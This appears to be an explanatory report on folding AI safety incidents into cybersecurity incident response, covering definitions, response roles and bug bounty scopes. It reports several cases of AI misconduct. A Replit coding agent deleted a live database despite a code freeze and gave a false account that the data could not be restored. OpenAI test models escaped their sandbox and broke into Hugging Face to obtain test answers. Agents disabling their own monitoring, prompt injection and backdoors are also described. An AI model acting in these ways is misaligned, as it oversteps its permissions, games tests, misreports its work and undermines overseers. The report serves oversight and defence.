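# Handling AI safety incidents through cybersecurity incident response

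## How cybersecurity incidents are handled and why AI failures were brought in

Cybersecurity incident response means detecting events that endanger computer systems or the information on them, limiting the damage, restoring service and telling the people who need to know. Companies and governments keep specialist teams for this, and over almost four decades those teams have developed written procedures, common reporting forms and routines for sharing warnings. Since about 2023 they have also handled incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these are attacks on AI systems, but governments are now applying the same procedures to the wider class of AI safety incidents. These are events in which an AI system's behaviour causes or nearly causes harm, whether or not anyone attacked it. One example is a chatbot giving a patient dangerous medical advice.

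### The response teams

The Morris worm led to the first cybersecurity response team. A graduate student released the worm, a self-replicating program, onto the early internet in November 1988, and it hit about 6,000 computers. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating efforts at Berkeley and MIT to identify and stop it. Neither man wanted to do that again, and Scherlis wrote a memo proposing a standing "National Computer Infection Action Team", which was later set up under a different name.

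On 13 December DARPA (1988) announced a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), with its coordination center at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agency reasoned that computer systems varied too much for any single organisation to have all the necessary expertise, so solutions had to come from an organised community of experts. Much of CERT's value therefore came from knowing which technical experts, site managers, officials and investigators to call. Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the SEI's magazine, reports that site managers' greatest difficulties in an emergency were often with communication and coordination among the affected sites rather than with technical problems.

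DARPA offered CERT as a prototype for other communities, and many copied it. Such a unit is generally called a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). It receives reports of security incidents, analyses them and coordinates the response. A CSIRT may serve one company or a whole country. According to Cybil Portal's *Team Types Within the Context of Services Frameworks*, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the international association of these teams, distinguishes CSIRTs from three other basic types of team. A security operations center monitors an organisation's systems for signs of trouble. A product security incident response team deals with flaws in the products a company sells. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organisation through which an industry exchanges threat information.

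ISACs originated in a 1998 presidential directive requiring federal agencies to encourage each critical industry to set one up, according to the trade publication HSToday. The National Council of ISACs now has 28 members, in fields such as health care, cars and communications. The members' operations centers hold daily and weekly calls with one another and run joint drills, according to the council's *About NCI*. The US government also wants an ISAC for AI.

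In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure at the national level. It works with companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which in January 2025 produced a playbook for voluntary reports of AI security incidents.

Suppose criminals get into a hospital's network through a flaw in a medical device. The hospital's operations center may spot them, and its CSIRT would run the response. The device maker's product team would prepare a fix, the health industry's ISAC would warn other hospitals, and CISA could warn everyone else. This arrangement depends on these groups knowing each other beforehand.

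### What the teams protect and what they exchange

Security specialists try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, so the theft of customer records is a loss of confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody alters information or systems without authority, and software that reaches customers with hostile code hidden inside has lost it. Availability means that information and systems work when their rightful users need them, and a website loses it when fake requests overwhelm the site. The competing legal definitions of a cybersecurity incident start from these properties, though some go further.

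When teams warn one another about an intrusion, they mostly share indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as a hostile network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that other organisations can look for on their own machines. For flaws that may not have been exploited yet, the normal practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, a coordinator such as CERT alerts every affected vendor, and the details are usually published only once a fix is available.

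Much of this information could embarrass the sender or help an attacker, so senders label it. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* provides four labels. Information marked red is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients can share amber information with people who need to know within their organisation and its clients, and green information with a wider professional community but not through public channels. Information marked clear can be published. Recipients who want to share more widely than the label allows must ask the source. The protocol is not a formal classification scheme, and it works because people who expect to need each other again tend to follow it.

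### The response cycle

The standard American guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces it from a 1991 predecessor through the first edition in 2004 and a revision in 2012 to revision 3 in April 2025. Most practitioners learned the job from the 2012 text, which described a cycle of four phases. The table compares those phases with the headings that replaced them.

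| Phase in the 2012 cycle | What responders do about an intrusion | Functions in revision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Assign roles and authority, keep logs and backups, rehearse | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Notice odd activity, decide whether it is an incident, find out how far it reaches | Detect, with Improvement |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Isolate affected machines, remove the intruder's software and access, restore clean systems | Respond and Recover, with Improvement |
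| Post-incident activity | Hold a lessons-learned meeting and correct what went wrong | Improvement |

The six functions come from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk. Improvement is a category within Identify.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two. A separate team could deal with each one and write up the lessons afterwards. Incidents now come often, and recovery can take weeks or months. An organisation that saved its lessons for a final meeting would learn them too late, so under revision 3, lessons feed into every function continuously. The revision also spreads the work beyond the technical team to executives with the authority to shut down a critical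 service, lawyers, press officers and the owners of the affected systems.

Revision 3 contains much less practical instruction than its predecessor because Nelson and his co-authors judged that techniques change too quickly, and differ too much between organisations, for one static document to cover them. They also let organisations keep whichever model suits them. A framework this loose is easy to apply to new kinds of technology, but it gives little help with the details, where AI systems differ most from ordinary software.

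### AI security and AI safety

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as the ability to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability under intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations.

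Their example comes from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message *m*, which noise on the line may garble. She therefore attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob receives *m′*, calculates CRC(*m′*) and compares the result with *S*. If they differ, he knows that the message changed on the way. But if Eve wants to deceive Bob, she can replace the message and calculate a new checksum to match, and Bob will notice nothing. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. The damage in both cases is an altered message, but a checksum protects only against accidents, and protecting against an adversary requires a shared secret.

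*When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes two real cases that show the same division. In the first, a British traffic-camera system misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. This was a safety failure, since nobody had attacked the system. In the second, a security failure, someone allegedly fed fraudulent prompts to an AI trading agent through its dashboard and got it to send away 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether. Lin et al. give the example of an attacker who hijacks and crashes a self-driving car, which involves both a security breach (the hijacking) and a safety failure (the crash).

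Some writers use "AI safety" for every kind of harm from AI, including malicious use, and the OECD post treats security as the part of safety that deals with malicious actors. Intent is also an awkward way to separate safety from security when the AI system itself breaks in. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), named such events "SI control incidents" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any adversary instructed, and those actions compromise the operator's limits or oversight. It could look the same on a network monitor as a break-in by a human attacker.

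### Why AI incidents went to the security teams

The earliest official argument for handling AI failures this way was that AI is software. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA in 2023, Lai and Spring argued that AI developers should apply existing security practices to everything from design to incident management, adapting them where necessary. They acknowledged that some problems are specific to AI, such as images crafted to make a car's vision system misclassify what it sees. But an attacker can often change a model's output more simply by compromising the ordinary software around it. This is a good argument about attackers, but it does not extend to a model that produces harmful output on its own, which Lai and Spring were not addressing.

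The other argument was practical. Computer security already had responders, forms, people to answer the phone at night, and the trust of companies with secrets to protect, all of which a separate system for AI incidents would have to develop. Nelson and his co-authors, for instance, tell organisations to monitor their networks, hardware and software "at all times", and those that cannot staff this themselves can hire a contractor.

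In November 2023, the SEI set up an AI Security Incident Response Team alongside the original CERT. People who discovered attacks on AI systems, or vulnerabilities in them, could report them on the web form that CERT already used for software flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. In July 2026, a new public platform, FLARE-AI, began to feed reports of AI flaws into CERT's existing disclosure system. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI explains that a person who finds a flaw in one model often tells only that model's vendor, although dozens of products may share the weakness. She says CERT's staff can check across vendors, give the flaw an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and notify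 everyone who needs to act. DARPA faced the same coordination problem in 1988, and reusing CERT's system for AI flaws looks clearly useful here.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for adding AI incident response to "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" (quoted in *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon, 2026). It assigned NIST to work with industry to incorporate AI into response teams' standards and equipment, including the "fly-away kits" that responders carry to a site.

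NIST put the idea to practitioners at a workshop on 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that AI incidents need no new discipline, only the same planning cycle with new assets and failure modes. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the classical cycle still applies but held that AI agents expose a gap in each phase. James Perry of CrowdStrike, another security company, had more doubts, arguing that traditional methods were not designed for AI infrastructure that is short-lived and often leaves no logs. All three abstracts appear in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). The speakers know the work firsthand, but their employers also sell security or cloud services, and NIST had placed them in a session on attacks against AI systems. Saul and Lambros's view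 that the cycle carries over is therefore some evidence about attacks, though Perry's doubts count against it, and weak evidence about malfunctions.

NIST staff have also been cautious on this point. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed updating the existing guidance for attacks on AI and writing separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, lists a revision of SP 800-61 among the agency's next tasks, along with possible new resources for model developers. The October guidance on control incidents, which contains ten voluntary practices, had already built on SP 800-61 and the Cybersecurity Framework, even though such incidents by definition involve no adversary.

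Nelson and his co-authors acknowledge that computing can go wrong for many reasons, such as power failures and natural disasters, but they limit their guide to cybersecurity events, and all seven of its example incidents begin with an attacker. This leaves open how to handle an incident that has no intruder. *When it comes to AI incidents* draws a comparison with food, since a leaf of lettuce can kill even when nobody has attacked the food supply.

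The four phases only partly suit the case of the chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice. If the security team's monitors look for intruders, they will probably miss the problem, and the team will first hear of it through a complaint from a patient or a doctor. The company can contain the harm by withdrawing the product, but there is no intruder to remove and no hostile address to send to an ISAC. Recovery is also different. Restoring a clean backup works after an intrusion because the system was sound before the intruder arrived, whereas the chatbot's backup holds the same model with the same fault. The team could still follow the usual procedure for preserving the records, warning other companies that use the model, and telling the people who relied on it. However, it would reach those steps only if whoever took the complaint had counted it as an incident.

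## Deciding whether an AI event is a cybersecurity incident

Whoever takes the first report of an AI failure has to decide whether it is a cybersecurity incident, and several US government definitions might help. CISA wrote two for attacks on AI systems, federal law has a general one, and three agencies added a definition of a "control incident" in October 2026. These definitions work well when an outsider attacks an AI system but are harder to apply when the system itself did the damage. They mostly leave out harm to people from an AI system's ordinary use.

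### Four definitions

The JCDC playbook contains CISA's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, dated January 2025. As Raunak and Cihon quote it, such an incident is an event that endangers, or is about to endanger, an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". The definition also covers any other system "enabled and/or created by the AI system" and the information stored on any of these systems. A company can therefore declare an incident before any damage occurs, and the incident can involve a website the model built, for example, rather than the model itself.

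In June 2024, CISA had used a narrower definition for an exercise with companies, which also required the event to cause a disruption that needed intervention. This condition excludes trivial events, but it makes it unclear whether thefts count, since a theft can leave everything running normally.

The federal definition is in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, part of the law on the security of federal agencies' systems. NIST repeats it in SP 800-61, so private companies that follow that guide also use it. An event qualifies if it jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", as in CISA's wording, except that the target can be any information or information system. In the text published by GovInfo, the government's online archive, an event also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, "law, security policies, security procedures,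 or acceptable use policies" (the last being an organisation's rules on how people may use its systems). The policy clause does not require any damage, so an employee who lends a colleague a password against the rules has caused an incident even if the colleague does nothing wrong with it.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls or measures must set the scope of the task or preserve human oversight, and they can be "explicit or implicit". For example, a developer who runs a test on an isolated network implies that the agent should stay on it, even without a written rule. An agent here means a system that can take in information from its surroundings and act autonomously towards a specified goal. The incident can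 happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. For example, an agent might issue a command to switch off its own monitoring that fails only because an engineer happened to rename the monitoring program the day before.

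Neither CISA's wordings nor the federal definition mentions intent. A teenager who breaks into a hospital's network out of curiosity causes a cybersecurity incident, just as a blackmailer would. Lin and colleagues proposed separating safety from security by intent. This distinction is useful for choosing defences, but a responder cannot use it to decide whether an event meets any of these definitions.

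### Source and target

In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA compare their new term, "control incident", with the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a system or information. One event can therefore be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's server without anyone directing it to.

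A cybersecurity incident and a control incident can each happen without the other. If a human thief copies a customer database, no AI system was the source. The footnote gives examples of control incidents outside computer security, such as agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission. It also lists exploiting a misconfiguration that a person left by mistake, which fits poorly because many security teams would treat that as a break-in.

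Raunak and Cihon had made a similar distinction in May 2026 between "AI as the object" of an attack and "AI as the subject" that causes harm. Their second category is much broader than control incidents because it includes people misusing a model and malfunctions such as invented facts. Nelson adds the case of an attacker using AI as a tool, which doesn't fit neatly as either an attack on AI or a control incident. When a criminal uses a model to write a more convincing phishing email, no AI system has been compromised, so CISA's working definition does not apply. The federal definition still would if the email got the criminal into someone's mailbox.

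Whether an event is a control incident depends heavily on whether the action was "uninstructed", a term the three agencies use for an action that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed. A footnote applies this to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. If the agent obeys, the agencies count its action as instructed. They also count an action as instructed if it comes from an intentional backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model to be triggered later. They do not treat the action in either case as "the primary cause of an SI control incident".

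This rule is sensible because the security procedure suits prompt injections, which have a culprit, usually involve a malicious page to block, and are useful to warn other companies about. The word "primary" also allows for mixed events. If planted text tells an agent to copy one file, and the agent then disables a monitor that nobody mentioned in order to finish the job, disabling the monitor looks uninstructed.

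The rule is harder to apply during an event, because responders may not know where an instruction came from. TechInformed describes government guidance on the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that a less privileged person manipulates into doing what that person could not do directly. The agent acts under its own identity, so its actions may look legitimate in the audit logs. A log entry showing that an agent opened a file could reflect a prompt injection, a control incident or normal work. To tell them apart, responders need the text the agent had read as well as a record of its actions.

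The wording also mentions only the operator and the adversary, not the ordinary user. Suppose a customer innocently asks a company's agent for something the company forbids, and the agent complies. Read literally, the wording makes this action uninstructed, because neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, even though the customer asked for it. The guidance also doesn't define "operator". This matters little when a developer tests its own agent in a laboratory, but it could matter a good deal once customers are using one.

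### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six events. A model's "weights" are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Event | CISA working definition, January 2025 | CISA exercise wording, June 2024 | Federal definition | Control incident, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes | Doubtful, because nothing stops working | Yes | No |
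| A prompt injection gets an agent to hand over an access key | Yes | Doubtful until someone uses the key | Yes | Not primarily, because the agent followed an attacker |
| A coding agent deletes a live database that it had permission to use | Probably, depending on "lawful authority" | Probably, on the same condition | Probably | Yes |
| An agent under test breaks into an outside system | Only if the target counts as an AI system or one that AI enabled or created | Same, and only if it causes disruption | Yes | Yes |
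| A chatbot encourages self-harm | No | No | Only if "law" means any law | Probably not |
| A biased model wrongly refuses people a benefit | No | No | Only if "law" means any law | No |

The theft of weights is clearly a loss of confidentiality. Its only doubtful cell is the one for the June 2024 condition, because the owner's copy of the model still works. Someone could argue that changing passwords afterwards is an intervention, but the owner would be responding to the theft, not to a disruption. Model theft is one of the first examples Raunak and Cihon give of an attack on AI, so a wording that leaves it in doubt is too narrow. The stolen access key raises the same problem. CISA's January 2025 definition is better because it does not include the June 2024 condition.

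Theft of weights would also be a control incident if an agent copied them without being instructed to. Under the October guidance, developers should pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could do this.

### The Replit deletion and "lawful authority"

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. A "code and action freeze" was in force, and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Its chat replies afterwards described unauthorised commands and "a catastrophic failure on my part". They also included the claim that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it by hand.

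Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore function and building a mode in which the agent could plan but not change the code.

OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the event as an AI incident because an AI system's actions led to harm. The entry is machine-written and refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. Anyone reconstructing such an event should be as careful with automated summaries as with the agent's own account.

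The cybersecurity definitions are harder to apply. The deletion obviously damaged availability. The database also plausibly counts as part of a system that AI "enabled and/or created", since Lemkin was using the agent to build software. Whether the agent acted "without lawful authority" is less obvious, because nobody broke in and the agent used working access to delete the database.

Section 3552 does not define "lawful authority". Software has no legal authority of its own, so any authority must come from the person or organisation it acts for. The agent had authority to make changes if working credentials are enough, but not if it needed Lemkin's permission, because he had ruled out changes.

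The permission reading is better because valid credentials can't be enough to establish lawful authority. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password also has valid credentials, but no security team would conclude that the intruder had lawful authority. The statute's next definition, as published on GovInfo, also supports this reading. It defines information security as protection from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption" and similar harms. Listing use separately from access suggests that someone who is allowed into a system can still use it in an unauthorised way, as when an employee takes home a customer list that she can open at work.

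One objection is that "lawful" may limit the question to whether the act was legal, and ignoring an instruction typed into a coding tool is not obviously illegal. The phrase also excludes deliberate outages, such as an administrator taking a server down for repairs. A mistake by an authorised tool is somewhere between a repair and a break-in, and a lawyer could argue for treating it as either.

If the test is whether the agent had permission, the same damage could be a cybersecurity incident in one case and not in another. Suppose there had been no freeze, and Lemkin had asked the agent to tidy up the database. If the agent misread the request and deleted everything, it would have been acting within a permission he had given. Responders would probably call that an accident rather than a cybersecurity incident. A company that keeps the database log but not the user's instructions would lack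 the evidence to tell the two cases apart.

Under the policy clause in the federal definition, an event can be an incident regardless of who had authority over the database. A code freeze is a protective measure, and breaking one is an incident if the organisation has written it into its security procedures. An instruction that one person typed to a tool is a weaker basis for calling the event an incident. It should not matter that software can't agree to follow a policy, because the statute refers to an "occurrence" and does not require a person to have committed the violation.

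An older federal definition would have avoided the argument over authority. NIST's glossary entry *Computer Security Incident* defines an incident as an occurrence that results in "actual or potential jeopardy" to the three security properties, and it does not mention authority. The Replit deletion clearly meets this definition, but so does a planned repair, which should not count as an incident.

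The deletion fits the control incident definition best, although the agencies wrote that definition more than a year later and mainly for companies that train and test advanced agents. The deletion was significant, and nobody had told the agent to do it. The agencies don't define "operator", but the agent seems to have crossed a limit whether the operator was Lemkin or Replit. Lemkin's freeze was an explicit limit, and Masad's statement that such a deletion "should never be possible" suggests that Replit had an implicit limit on what an agent in development could do to live data. If a confirmation screen had stopped the command, the event would have been a near-miss.

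### An agent that breaks out of a test

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data, reported an intrusion into its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). An autonomous AI agent had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, and had moved through multiple internal clusters over a weekend. The company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, removed what it called the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. At that stage it did not know which model the agent was using.

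Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models found a previously unknown flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production database to get the answers to the test. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

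The federal definition clearly applies, because only Hugging Face could authorise access to its internal data, and it had not. CISA's narrower definition is less certain to apply, because it covers incidents affecting AI systems and whatever they enable or create. Hugging Face's platform stores and processes AI models and data, so it probably qualifies. If the models had instead broken into a shop's ordinary accounting server, the shop would have suffered a cybersecurity incident but perhaps not an "AI cybersecurity incident", even though AI carried out the entire attack. OpenAI's own test environment might still have qualified as a target in that case, since the models had exploited flaws there to escape.

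Whether the break-in was "uninstructed" depends on how specifically the action is described. OpenAI had prompted the models to carry out advanced attacks, so in one sense they did as instructed. But the instruction was for a test that was meant to stay inside an isolated network, and nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The October definition handles this fairly well because it refers to the "intended task scope", though a developer who describes that scope vaguely will find it harder to say afterwards that an agent left it.

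The models' apparent purpose does not change the classification. Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines even though OpenAI found no malicious aim and a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

Some smaller events in OpenAI's review show how the two definitions differ. The models used publicly exposed credentials to log in to four accounts on other services. These were cybersecurity incidents, if minor ones, because exposing a credential does not authorize others to use it. The models also used ordinary public websites for pasting text and taking screenshots, and OpenAI found no compromise of those sites. The sites probably suffered no cybersecurity incident, unless the models broke the sites' acceptable use policies. For OpenAI, this was still part of a control incident, because the test was not supposed to give the models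 general internet access.

Such events may not be rare. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations that summer. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes were possible.

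### The chatbot and the eligibility model

A chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself has not lost confidentiality or availability. It is hard to argue that its integrity has failed either, because nobody has tampered with it, even though its designers didn't want that answer. The same goes for a model that screens benefit applications and wrongly refuses one group of people because it learned from biased past decisions. The same refusals would be a cybersecurity incident if an attacker had caused them by corrupting the training data.

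Under the policy clause of the federal definition, an occurrence that violates "law" can qualify as an incident. "Law" there most naturally means law about the security or proper use of systems, because the other items in the list are security policies, security procedures and acceptable use policies, and the clause sits among definitions about information security. Read literally, the clause could cover a discriminatory benefits model, since discrimination in public benefits is often illegal and the model may well run on a federal agency's own computers. It might also cover the chatbot, where a law forbids what it did. But the literal reading would make any illegal act involving an agency a cybersecurity incident, including a late payment to a supplier. The older glossary wording does not include "law".

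More strangely, the reference to acceptable use policies, read literally, could make a user's question the incident rather than the chatbot's answer. For example, if a chatbot company's policy bars users from asking about self-harm, a distressed user who asks has violated it.

The chatbot's harmful reply might count as a control incident, but only if the definition is stretched. Many chatbots can now search, remember and send messages, so some would count as agents, and the company very likely has a rule against encouraging self-harm. If that rule helps to define the chatbot's "intended task scope", a harmful reply might be an uninstructed action that breaks it. However, the agencies wrote the definition for agents escaping their limits, and on this reading nearly every bad answer would be a control incident. The argument would be more persuasive if the chatbot had messaged the user on its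 own initiative after its operator had restricted it to answering questions. The eligibility model does not meet the definition under any reading, because it scores applications as instructed and stays within its task.

On the natural reading, both events fall outside all four definitions. Raunak and Cihon propose a category that could include them, "AI-induced incidents", in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. They list encouraging self-harm as an example, but add that the category might cover only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. The chatbot incident could still qualify under that limit, but the wrongful refusal of a housing benefit might not, which would put it outside this fifth definition too.

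### Taking the first call

Control Global's opinion piece *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* argues that there is a similar problem with industrial equipment. Response plans begin only after someone has identified an event as cyber-related, and many security staff take that to mean a data breach. The article's examples of unintentional failures include the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which faulty sensor data misled the flight control system, and a 2008 power outage that affected about three million people in Florida. An AI company's helpdesk would have the same problem. If the person on duty asked only whether someone had hacked the company, they would answer no for the Replit deletion, the chatbot and the eligibility model, and end the call without starting the response plan.

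It is better to ask first what happened to a system, to information or to a person. Hugging Face could see damage to its systems and start containing it without knowing the cause. Identifying the source took five more days and another company's help. When a system is damaged, it makes sense to open a cybersecurity incident immediately and decide later whether it is also a control incident. A responder who waits to learn whether an agent was following planted instructions will lose time, and the agent may still be running.

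Meanwhile, the person on duty should ask someone to save the evidence needed to resolve the doubtful cells: the user's and operator's instructions, the text the agent read, the permissions it held, and any freeze or policy in force. Much of this is not in an ordinary security log, and some of it may disappear when the session closes.

When an AI event harms a person but no system, none of the four definitions requires the security team to act. Neither does CISA's playbook, which excludes safety topics. The call should still be recorded as an AI safety incident and assigned to someone who can change the product. A complaint about the chatbot at least describes something alarming. But an applicant refused by the eligibility model sees only her own letter, and her call sounds like an ordinary appeal, so the helpdesk will discover the fault only if someone is comparing the appeals.

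## Deciding whether the safety team or the security team leads

After someone records an AI incident, a company has to decide which team will lead the response. At a company that develops AI models, the choice is usually between the security team, which protects systems and data from attackers, and the safety team, which studies how the models behave and trains them to refuse dangerous requests. A company that only buys AI tools may have no safety team, so it chooses between the security team and whoever runs the product. The lead team will rate the incident on its own severity scale, and its habits will influence how many people hear about the incident and how soon anyone switches the system off.

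### Roles in published frameworks

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, gives a sample division of roles in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The roles are an incident commander, an AI engineer, a legal and compliance officer and a communications officer. The commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, but the engineer carries out both. The engineer is also accountable for the technical investigation. The legal and compliance officer gives input before a model goes offline and is accountable for what the company tells outsiders.

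The matrix has no safety team. A second matrix divides the work of writing and running response playbooks among security architects, operations staff, developers and product managers, and it has no safety team either. CoSAI tells readers to adapt the main matrix, so a company could make a safety researcher the commander. But CoSAI wrote the framework to "equip security teams", and a company that copies it will probably appoint someone from security.

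CoSAI also gives two lists of incident types that don't quite match. The executive summary has four groups: performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethics and bias incidents, and misuse. The main text covers only "AI security incidents" and sorts them by whether they affect data, models, deployment, infrastructure or interaction with users. Its only entry on bias gives an example of someone exploiting the bias. CoSAI advises companies to keep playbooks for bias and for models that lose accuracy over time, but all six of its sample playbooks cover attacks. A security team using the framework would know that a biased model is an AI incident but would have to write its own procedure for handling it.

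In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, based its definition on failures instead. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) explains that In-Q-Tel's 2024 guidebook defines an AI incident as an event, intentional or unintentional, in which an AI system's undesirable or unexpected behaviour causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. An earlier In-Q-Tel white paper classed backdoors, poisoned data and model extraction as intentional, and unauthorised decisions, discrimination and user error as unintentional.

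Brennen does not assign the lead to any department. She lists nine topics that a company's policy should settle, including triage, how to reproduce the fault and how to preserve evidence. Two of the topics, who makes decisions during an incident and who is accountable for the response, are easy to confuse. A safety researcher may be the best person to decide that a model is too dangerous to leave running, but she will hesitate if a vice-president she hasn't consulted is accountable for the lost sales.

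In-Q-Tel analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95 percent involved no attacker. If that still held, a security team in charge of all AI incidents would spend most of its time outside its specialty. The true share of attacks is probably higher, because companies often keep intrusions quiet, and the figures predate today's chatbots and agents. But attacks would have to be many times more common than publicly reported to make up most AI incidents.

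Leading AI developers publish little about who leads the response to an incident. Google has at least one specialist who belongs to neither the safety team nor the security team. Jolanda Kumakaw, listed as a speaker for NIST's May 2026 workshop, works on crisis and escalation management for the company's generative AI products. OpenAI (2026) was more explicit about who receives outside reports when it opened a public reward programme for safety flaws alongside its existing one for security flaws. It said that its safety and security teams would both sort the reports and might pass them to each other "depending on scope and ownership".

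### Reward programmes as evidence of ownership

Companies have long paid outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. The rules of these vulnerability reward programmes, or bug bounties, must state which flaws the company will pay for, so they give some idea of what its security team considers its job.

Security processes for handling vulnerabilities were late to include safety flaws. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Microsoft had extended its severity scale to AI by then, but Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that the scale was focused on security issues "at the moment".

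Four large developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, now accept reports of both safety and security problems, but they divide them differently. Anthropic's public policy, updated in May 2026, covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and directs reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts to a separate email address. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* doesn't pay for reports of harmful content, but researchers can submit them through the security team's portal by selecting "AI derived harm". Google's October 2025 programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues" but invites people to report them elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

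| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Harmful actions by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety programme, if it reliably hijacks someone else's agent | Outside the public programmes; private campaigns for some harms | Safety programme, if the harm is plausible and material |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Separate safety address, plus special programmes | Security programme, if the agent gets round a permission prompt |
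| Microsoft | Security programme, if it affects someone other than the attacker | Same portal, unpaid | Security programme, if an attacker caused them |
| Google | Excluded as a technique, though attacks that alter a victim's account or data qualify | Excluded, but reports welcome | Same as for prompt injection |

A security team may still handle a problem that its company's reward programme excludes. Google did not consider a reward programme right for content issues, which is a view about payment. Minor jailbreaks take little time or skill to find, so a company that paid for each one would attract thousands of reports. A separate reporting address is better evidence of which team owns a problem, because it determines who reads the report first. OpenAI's rule on passing reports between teams is better still, since it allows for cases where ownership is in doubt.

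The companies have also found their own rules hard to explain. Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, security engineering managers at Google, admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported. Google responded by putting its abuse and security rewards in a single table.

### Jailbreaks

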